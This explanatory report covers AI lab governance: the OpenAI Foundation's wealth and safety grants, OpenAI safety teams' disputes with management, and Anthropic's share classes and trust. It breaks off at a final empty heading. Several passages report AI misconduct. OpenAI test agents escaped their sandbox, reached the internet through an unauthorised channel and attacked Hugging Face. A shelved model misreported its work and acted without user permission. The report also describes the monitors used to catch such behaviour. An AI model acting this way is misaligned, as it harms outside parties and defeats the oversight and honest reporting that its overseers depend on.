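The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with assets of about $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the tax filing that disclosed these figures. About $140.2 billion was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the company was worth about $540 billion. The foundation had more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, and the total has almost certainly grown since.

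In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets annually. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that this rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity.

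| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | about $41 million | 0.025% |
| AI resilience grants in preparation in 2026 | over $130 million | 0.08% |
| Grants approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| What a 5% payout rule would require each year | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Long-term pledge for health and AI resilience | $25 billion | 15% |

The figure for 2025 makes the foundation look stingier than it was. It received its shares only two months before the year ended, and it can use them for grants only by selling them or finding recipients willing to take them. The recipients are more revealing than the percentage. In December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups, chosen from nearly 3,000 applicants. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025),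 few specialise in technology, and they include dance companies and journalism organisations. A youth orchestra group in Pittsburgh received $90,000. It proposed to explore, among other things, an app that would match rehearsal recordings with the conductor's comments.

These may well be good grants, but they left only about half a million dollars of the year's total for everything else, so AI safety can have received no more than that.

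### What went to safety in 2026

The foundation grew quickly in 2026. In March, Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. It reached that target early. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

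It is much harder to find out how much of this went to AI safety. The foundation's term "AI resilience" covers a good deal more than safety. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, lists four initial areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and "AI model safety", which concerns whether models are truthful, reliable and under human control. He wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as one part of a larger problem.

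He announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would name the recipients soon. If it split the money equally among the four areas, which is only a guess, model safety would get about $33 million. That is slightly more than Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, though the foundation's assets are thousands of times as large as that grant.

In late November, none of the ten headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced these recipients. The page had items on public health data, AI forecasts for small farmers and the year's community grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for research outside the labs, but OpenAI announced the grant in its own name, not the foundation's.

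The $25 billion pledge has no published timetable and covers disease research as well as resilience. At its 2026 pace of about $1.5 billion a year, the foundation would need nearly 17 years to commit it all. In three years, the period for which Christiano first estimated a 15% risk, it would commit about $4.5 billion across all its programmes. If he is right about the timing, most of the pledge would come too late to help with the danger that worries him most.

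### How long a new grant-maker needs

The foundation had good reasons for starting slowly. At the beginning of 2025 it was still a small charity with a part-time board. To give away a billion dollars responsibly, it needed people who could judge proposals, check budgets and follow up on results, and it had almost none.

Taylor named five senior hires in March. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His programme announced its first $100 million of grants in April. His experience probably explains much of that speed, because someone who has funded a field for years already knows which researchers could use more money.

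The safety programme was at an earlier stage. In August, ten months after receiving its fortune, the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations. One advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, was for a "founding grantmaker" who would help set the strategy, investigate proposals and find people to start new organisations.

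A good grant-maker might need several months to learn what other funders already support, and a new testing organisation would need a year or more to hire staff and produce useful work, so it would be unfair to expect many results by the end of 2026. But lack of staff can't explain everything, because the foundation could have given money to existing safety groups, or asked an experienced funder to distribute it, while it looked for its own specialist. In 2025 it chose 208 community groups with help from outside advisers.

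### The conflict of interest

The foundation's future grants depend on OpenAI's share price, and nearly all the directors who can limit what OpenAI does also oversee its business.

Suppose the safety committee delayed an important model by three months and the shares lost 5% of their value, a figure chosen only for illustration. The foundation's equity would fall by about $7 billion, seven times what it approved in grants over eight months. Even a director who wasn't greedy might hesitate, thinking that $7 billion could pay for a great deal of medical research while the delay might achieve nothing. The company's directors aren't allowed to weigh stockholders' financial interests, including the foundation's, in a safety decision. But a director could reply that the foundation's grants serve the mission too, so the rule doesn't fully remove the temptation.

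The conflict extends to the safety grants. The new programme is meant to fund independent testing of AI models, and its officer will recommend grants to the foundation's board. A group that publishes damaging findings about an OpenAI model could then have to ask eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI's board, to renew its grant. It might soften its report without anyone asking it to. The foundation could easily fix much of this by letting outside reviewers, or the other two directors, make the final decision on these grants.

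The evidence so far is mixed on whether the foundation's money discourages recipients from criticising OpenAI. PICO California, a network of community groups, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI. The foundation still gave it $450,000, with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and PICO's director said it would stay active in the coalition. But OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including members of the same coalition, and demanded their internal communications. It said it was looking for links to Musk. A nonprofit deciding whether to criticise OpenAI would probably consider both the grant and the subpoenas.

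Orson Aguilar, who helps lead the coalition, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was real or just "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared it with California's health insurers, which began as nonprofits and became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the insurers' boards. Those foundations could criticise the insurers freely but had no control over them. The OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI, an arrangement that includes shared directors.

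OpenAI sees the link between the company and the charity as an advantage. Taylor wrote when the restructuring closed that the more the company succeeds, the more its nonprofit will have to spend. The foundation describes itself as a separate organisation that "operates independently". Defenders of the structure can point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs and uses its wealth to fund science. Critics answer that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

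Taylor's argument is convincing for disease research, where a higher share price pays for more work, but much less convincing for safety, because the decision that best protects the public may lower the company's value.

### Selling some shares without losing control

The coalition wants the foundation to diversify its assets, mainly in case AI companies lose value. Selling shares would also provide cash for grants, and the foundation would lose very little control, because its right to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of stock.

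At the end of 2025, 1% of the company was worth about $5.4 billion. If the foundation sold that much, its stake would fall from 26% to 25%. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would then need 89% of their own votes to remove its directors, instead of 90%. The sale would slightly weaken the foundation's protection, but it could pay for more than three years of grants at the foundation's 2026 pace, or for about 160 programmes of $33 million, the amount guessed for model safety.

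A much larger sale would raise more money but make the foundation's directors easier to remove. If the foundation reduced its stake to 10%, the other shareholders could remove them with 74% of their votes. The sale would raise $86 billion at the same price, although selling so many shares would probably lower the price. The foundation would also have less to lose from delaying a model, which would make its remaining control easier to use.

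## What safety teams at OpenAI have changed

OpenAI's safety employees can't overrule anybody, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a model's release. But they run the tests and often see failures first. Several of their disputes with management have become public since 2023.

When OpenAI does what a safety team asked for, the team's effect depends on who else was pressing for the same thing. If a regulator or a big customer was also demanding it, OpenAI might have done it anyway.

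### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set itself four years to solve the main technical problems and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models.

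OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem of alignment. That amount was fixed and would not grow with the company. OpenAI expected many teams to work on alignment, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to all of the promised computing power.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, used 100 units over the next year and tripled its use every year after that. Over four years it would use 4,000 units, and the 20 units it had promised would be 0.5% of the total.

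OpenAI also never explained how it would spread the 20% over the four years, according to someone familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team might have received 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

About six people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. It got far less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

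If OpenAI meant to spread the promised computing power evenly over four years, the team should have received about 4% by the time OpenAI disbanded it ten months later, at least twice the 1% to 2% it reportedly got. But that amount is also consistent with a plan to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, and on that schedule nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI may even have kept the promise by now, since a fifth of its 2023 computing power is probably small by 2026 standards, but that would have done little for researchers who needed chips in early 2024.

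The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But it depended entirely on OpenAI for its resources, and the company could cut them at short notice. An outside group with a signed grant agreement would have had a more reliable budget, though probably no safety funder in 2023 could have paid for a fifth of a frontier lab's computing power.

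### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point" (quoted in OODA Loop). His team had struggled to get computing power, and he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. According to the sources, he had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, and both accounts could be right. If the five sources are right, the board's defeat also weakened safety employees who had no part in the decision to dismiss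 Altman.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. It said it had moved them into its main research organisation. Holmes considers the case for this in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model may well have more influence on it than a separate team would, but they also have to answer to managers who want the model finished.

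Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They wanted to focus more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories of how to control far more powerful ones. So they disagreed with Leike partly about what kind of safety research works, not only about money.

In his final message, Leike urged OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture. "I am counting on you," he wrote, according to Goldman (2024). He joined Anthropic the same month.

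### Where the other teams' work went

The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 to do independent policy research, and its members moved to other teams. Mission Alignment, a small group, promoted OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company. OpenAI broke it up in February 2026 and made its head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The company called the change a routine reorganisation.

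OpenAI kept most of these people's skills by moving them to other teams. But an adviser who joins another team takes on its deadlines, and it may then be nobody's job to tell the chief executive that the company isn't ready for what it is building.

OpenAI's Preparedness team dealt with dangerous capabilities such as hacking. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness within its Safety Systems organisation, whose job included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The critics write that OpenAI dissolved the team just before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026. But much of the work continued without the team, at least in this case. OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework, the set of rules associated with the team, and those rules delayed an important model that summer.

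Those rules don't give safety staff the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior employees recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the foundation's safety committee oversees the decisions. Management can also change the rules, and was rewriting them in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

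### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later.

OpenAI had received a warning about seven weeks before it detected the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent that was using an unauthorised channel and had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into a related problem, but the people leading it did not understand how serious the agents' behaviour was. They repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed.

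It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether the team that noticed the behaviour asked anyone to stop the work. If it did, this was a serious defeat for the safety staff. Otherwise, the problem was that employees who saw something alarming had no clear instructions about whom to tell. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early signs.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag misconduct. It used them on many training runs but not on these tests. The company later concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its researchers had already developed much of this protection, but nobody had made it compulsory.

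Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the agents' behaviour. They published their report on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026), so the public doesn't have to rely entirely on the company's version.

### The new rules and the pause in training

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the pause on that run began when OpenAI disclosed the incident, it lasted between five and six weeks.

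OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to software tools and is at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20% more computing power. The percentage happens to match the 2023 promise, but this computing power goes to monitoring current models, whereas the Superalignment team wanted to learn how to control future ones.

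Another change gave employees some formal control over when work stops. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer on duty can therefore interrupt an expensive training run, whereas Leike could not get the chips he asked for even as the head of a team. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart.

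Safety researchers probably designed much of this, but they were not the main reason OpenAI adopted it. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments were also putting pressure on OpenAI. In June the Trump administration had asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages and was approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI also had to comply with a new California law on frontier AI and was following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

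The Preparedness Framework itself had a clearer effect on GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model that was not involved in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI told Axios that it had expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

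OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that announcement. It accepted a short delay while its main competitor kept going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just insisted its protections were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to go public.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

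On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model wrote better than its predecessor and could finish harder tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside services when that might be unsafe.

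Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead of fixing this one for release.

This is the best public evidence that safety employees have changed a major decision at OpenAI. Management gave up a model that was almost ready to sell because of what the staff's own tests found. Altman and Brockman had said when Leike left that they would concentrate on this kind of testing, so OpenAI's approach to safety research produced at least one result that outsiders could see.

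Other people also wanted OpenAI to be careful. California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Former researchers' warnings had spread widely online, and some employees had resigned. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hesitate, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or takes unapproved actions.

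A shortage of computing power may also have played a part. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company with little capacity to spare for its existing customers loses less by postponing another demanding model.

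The decision probably didn't hurt OpenAI much. It released two other models in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and it released a successor in November, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The staff may have had little power to force a decision, but management could act on the deception before the launch only because the staff had measured it. Without their tests, OpenAI would probably have learned about it from its customers.

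OpenAI had already made such tests harder to ignore. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before employees can use them. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training method behind the summer's incident. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI has an obvious interest in looking careful before a stock-market listing, but the delays to Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support its claim.

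### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August.

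Workers at OpenAI and other AI labs asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask their employers to slow down at once. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind, so employees who want a slower race have good reason to appeal to a government that can influence all the labs.

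OpenAI quickly supported the employees' open letter. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. In September Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI also promised in a policy document to advocate for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

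It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. By the end of July, Altman was talking about pacing AI development, but he had also been shaken by the attack on Hugging Face. The letter's signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so it was not simply a case of staff putting pressure on management.

The letter also asked for something that cost the companies very little. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, as TechRadar reports in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Resisting would have meant turning down government business, and both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms despite the appeal.

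OpenAI's employees had far more influence in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made no such threat, but they offered their credibility, and they didn't need board seats to do so. An official who wants the power to slow AI can now cite more than a thousand people who build it, including some of its most senior researchers.

### What the staff won and lost

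| Episode | What safety staff wanted | What OpenAI did | Who else pushed the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | The promised computing power | Gave far less, then disbanded the team | Nobody with comparable power after Sutskever lost his |
| Agents' misconduct, May to July 2026 | Unclear; a team noticed an early sign | Continued, then resumed testing | Nobody, as outsiders didn't know |
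| Training and monitoring, July to August 2026 | Wider use of existing protections | Paused some training and made monitoring compulsory | Government officials, after a public attack |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required | Delayed the release by some weeks | US officials worried about hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Action on deception and unapproved behaviour | Shelved the model | Investigators, former staff and probably customers |
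| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government tools for slowing AI | Endorsed the aim | Senior executives at several labs |

The entry on training and monitoring partly relies on inference, since OpenAI has not published what individual employees asked for before the attack.

The safety staff did badly when they wanted something expensive and had no powerful allies, and better when a public failure or a government gave management another reason to agree. That could mean they added little to what outsiders would have achieved anyway, or that inside and outside pressure are both needed. An official can demand a safer model, but someone inside the company has to discover that the model is deceptive and know which protections would help.

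On the second view, outside money and inside staff are more effective together than separately. A funder who pays for advocacy or independent testing may give OpenAI's researchers the support they lacked in 2024.

### Why quiet successes are hard to see

Six episodes are a small and unusual sample of several years of work. Reporters find out within hours when a well-known researcher resigns, and Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI in addition to Leike and Sutskever, including the co-founder John Schulman. But an engineer who persuades a colleague to remove a harmful task from a training run has nothing to announce, and the model that might have misbehaved is never created.

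The public list of disputes between safety staff and management can establish little by itself about how often the staff win. Suppose they won 30 of 40 disputes, but the public heard about eight of the ten defeats and only three of the victories. The staff would appear to have lost nearly three quarters of their disputes when they had actually won three quarters. These numbers are invented, and the true win rate could just as well be low.

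OpenAI described at least one success of this quieter kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees using a model designed for long tasks saw new types of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build better tests. Outsiders know about this only because OpenAI chose to publish it, on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

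Companies tend to publish successes that make them look good, so their own reports can't fully correct the bias. Some defeats also stay hidden. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, or even to mention that the agreement existed. They risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many was most of the money they could ever give to safety work. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo did speak openly, saying he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

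Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares under it, and that the company would change the agreements. Former employees have been able to speak more freely since then, so public complaints could have risen after 2024 even if OpenAI treated its safety staff no worse than before.

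## How Anthropic's founders and trust share control

Safety staff at OpenAI had to persuade the people who ran the company. Seven former employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, decided to run their own lab and started Anthropic in 2021. They had left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives the company's expected value as $1.5 trillion.

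*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in 2023, gives the founders' case for building another lab. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, and a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so safety researchers need large models to study. Because those models are expensive, a safety-minded lab has to earn or raise a lot of money. The founders also hoped a lab near the frontier could influence how other companies behave and what governments require. Their plan works only if they can still put safety first after investors have paid for the models.

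### Five classes of shares

In August 2026, Anthropic's founders began preparing a class of stock that would give the company's leaders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the structure that applies once the shares are listed:

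| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
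| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include electing the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

The founders own much less of the company's value. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports, and Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund of its own. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company.

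A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders split on a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes favoured, 60% of the Class F votes would also go to it, and it would pass. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are divided.

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in their joint company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the voting rule as a majority of the continuing founders. If only three were left, two of them could decide every general vote at Anthropic.

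Once the Class F share is gone, the board splits into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile shareholder to take over quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain power as the founders leave.

Employees' Class E shares let them vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus show that employees who join a rival such as OpenAI lose these shares, and with them their vote (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Rijo also found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote donated shares belonging to two charities, so the shares give the charities no say in the company.

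### Who would win a dispute

If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and the founders disagreed, the trustees couldn't order a delay, because the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They would have to act through the directors they had chosen.

On paper, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three on a full board of seven if all four agree. They could delay the model or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to remove these directors, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats.

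But one of the four seats was empty for much of 2026. A director resigned in May, and the trust had not appointed a replacement by 7 October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left six directors: three chosen by the trust, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, he could have released the model over the objections of all three directors chosen by the trust.

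The new structure gives the trust the right to fill a majority of the authorised board seats. If the trust leaves a seat vacant, its appointees may not be a majority of the directors at a meeting, but it can correct this at any time by appointing someone.

The founders have the stronger position on shareholder proposals and in elections for the remaining directors. A sale of the company would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block a takeover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors couldn't have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him. Anthropic's founders and the trust's directors would both be free to refuse such an offer.

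The trust's position is weaker if the staff support the founders, because the two groups together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz concluded. The filing's description of the shares is consistent with this, but it also shows why the founders can't overrule the trust with an ordinary vote: they have a majority on general matters, which don't include the trust's seats. It is probably the employees' separate votes on specified protections that allow the two groups to change the trust's powers.

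OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman. If Anthropic's staff were as loyal to Dario Amodei, they wouldn't need to make that threat, because they could help the founders vote to overrule the trustees. The trustees could safely dismiss him only if they had first persuaded a good part of the staff. That gives them a strong reason to explain their decision, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

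The staff could also refuse to help the founders. Many employees joined because they worry about AI's risks, and they may be harder to win over than ordinary shareholders. But most own stock, and they work for the people who would be asking for their votes.

### From investors' override to founders' override

Earlier versions of the structure let investors overrule the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics pointed to this, and the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

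Anthropic created the trust to protect the public, but shareholders' power to override it was hard to examine from outside. The company's charter contained no override provision, so loops inferred that it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, after the public had waited more than three years to see the trust's rules, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus.

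According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. Investors who have a legal way out have less reason to undermine the guardians by other means, as Unilever did at Ben & Jerry's.

With the listing, the power to overrule the trust matters much less to ordinary investors. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If Mowshowitz is right, that power now belongs mainly to the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

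Investors and suppliers still have practical control through their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published version. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A director who wanted to delay a profitable model might have to consider whether the delay would make Anthropic miss one of Google's targets.

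Anthropic could probably afford a delay of a few months, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so it couldn't afford to stop growing for long.

### How independent the trust is

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026. Consultation can be harmless, since the company may know of good candidates, but it also gives the founders a chance to object to a candidate they think would be difficult.

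By late October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, and the trust had four members and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in the summer. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment five days before the filing.

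None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety, although Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust had more safety expertise when Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of its first five trustees.

People who have run large organisations may be good at choosing directors, which is most of the trust's job, but they would have to rely on others to tell them that a model was dangerous. The members of the board's safety and risk committee have a similar problem. They are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a lot about testing products that can kill people, which may help him ask good questions about a model. He would still need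 an expert who doesn't work for the founders to check the answers.

The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is electing directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five, and the number was due to rise to three. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* dates its right to elect a majority to November 2024. The trust's directors became a majority only about 17 months later, in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. They lost that majority the next month when one of them resigned. Trustees who badly wanted a check on the founders would probably have filled these seats faster.

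A trustee also left to join the company. Trustees can't profit from Anthropic's shares, but a trustee who hopes to work there has another reason to stay on good terms with the founders. The trust could remove most of this temptation by barring trustees from jobs at Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust.

The founders will also have some influence over the search for directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee. The trust still makes the final choice for its own seats.

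There is no public case of the trust overruling the founders. That may be because the founders usually do what the trustees advise, or because the trustees rarely disagree. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, but Anthropic publishes the report and defines its own measures of success in it. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trustees could give readers more evidence by publishing their own account of what they asked the company to change and whether it agreed.

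### Decisions that cost Anthropic something

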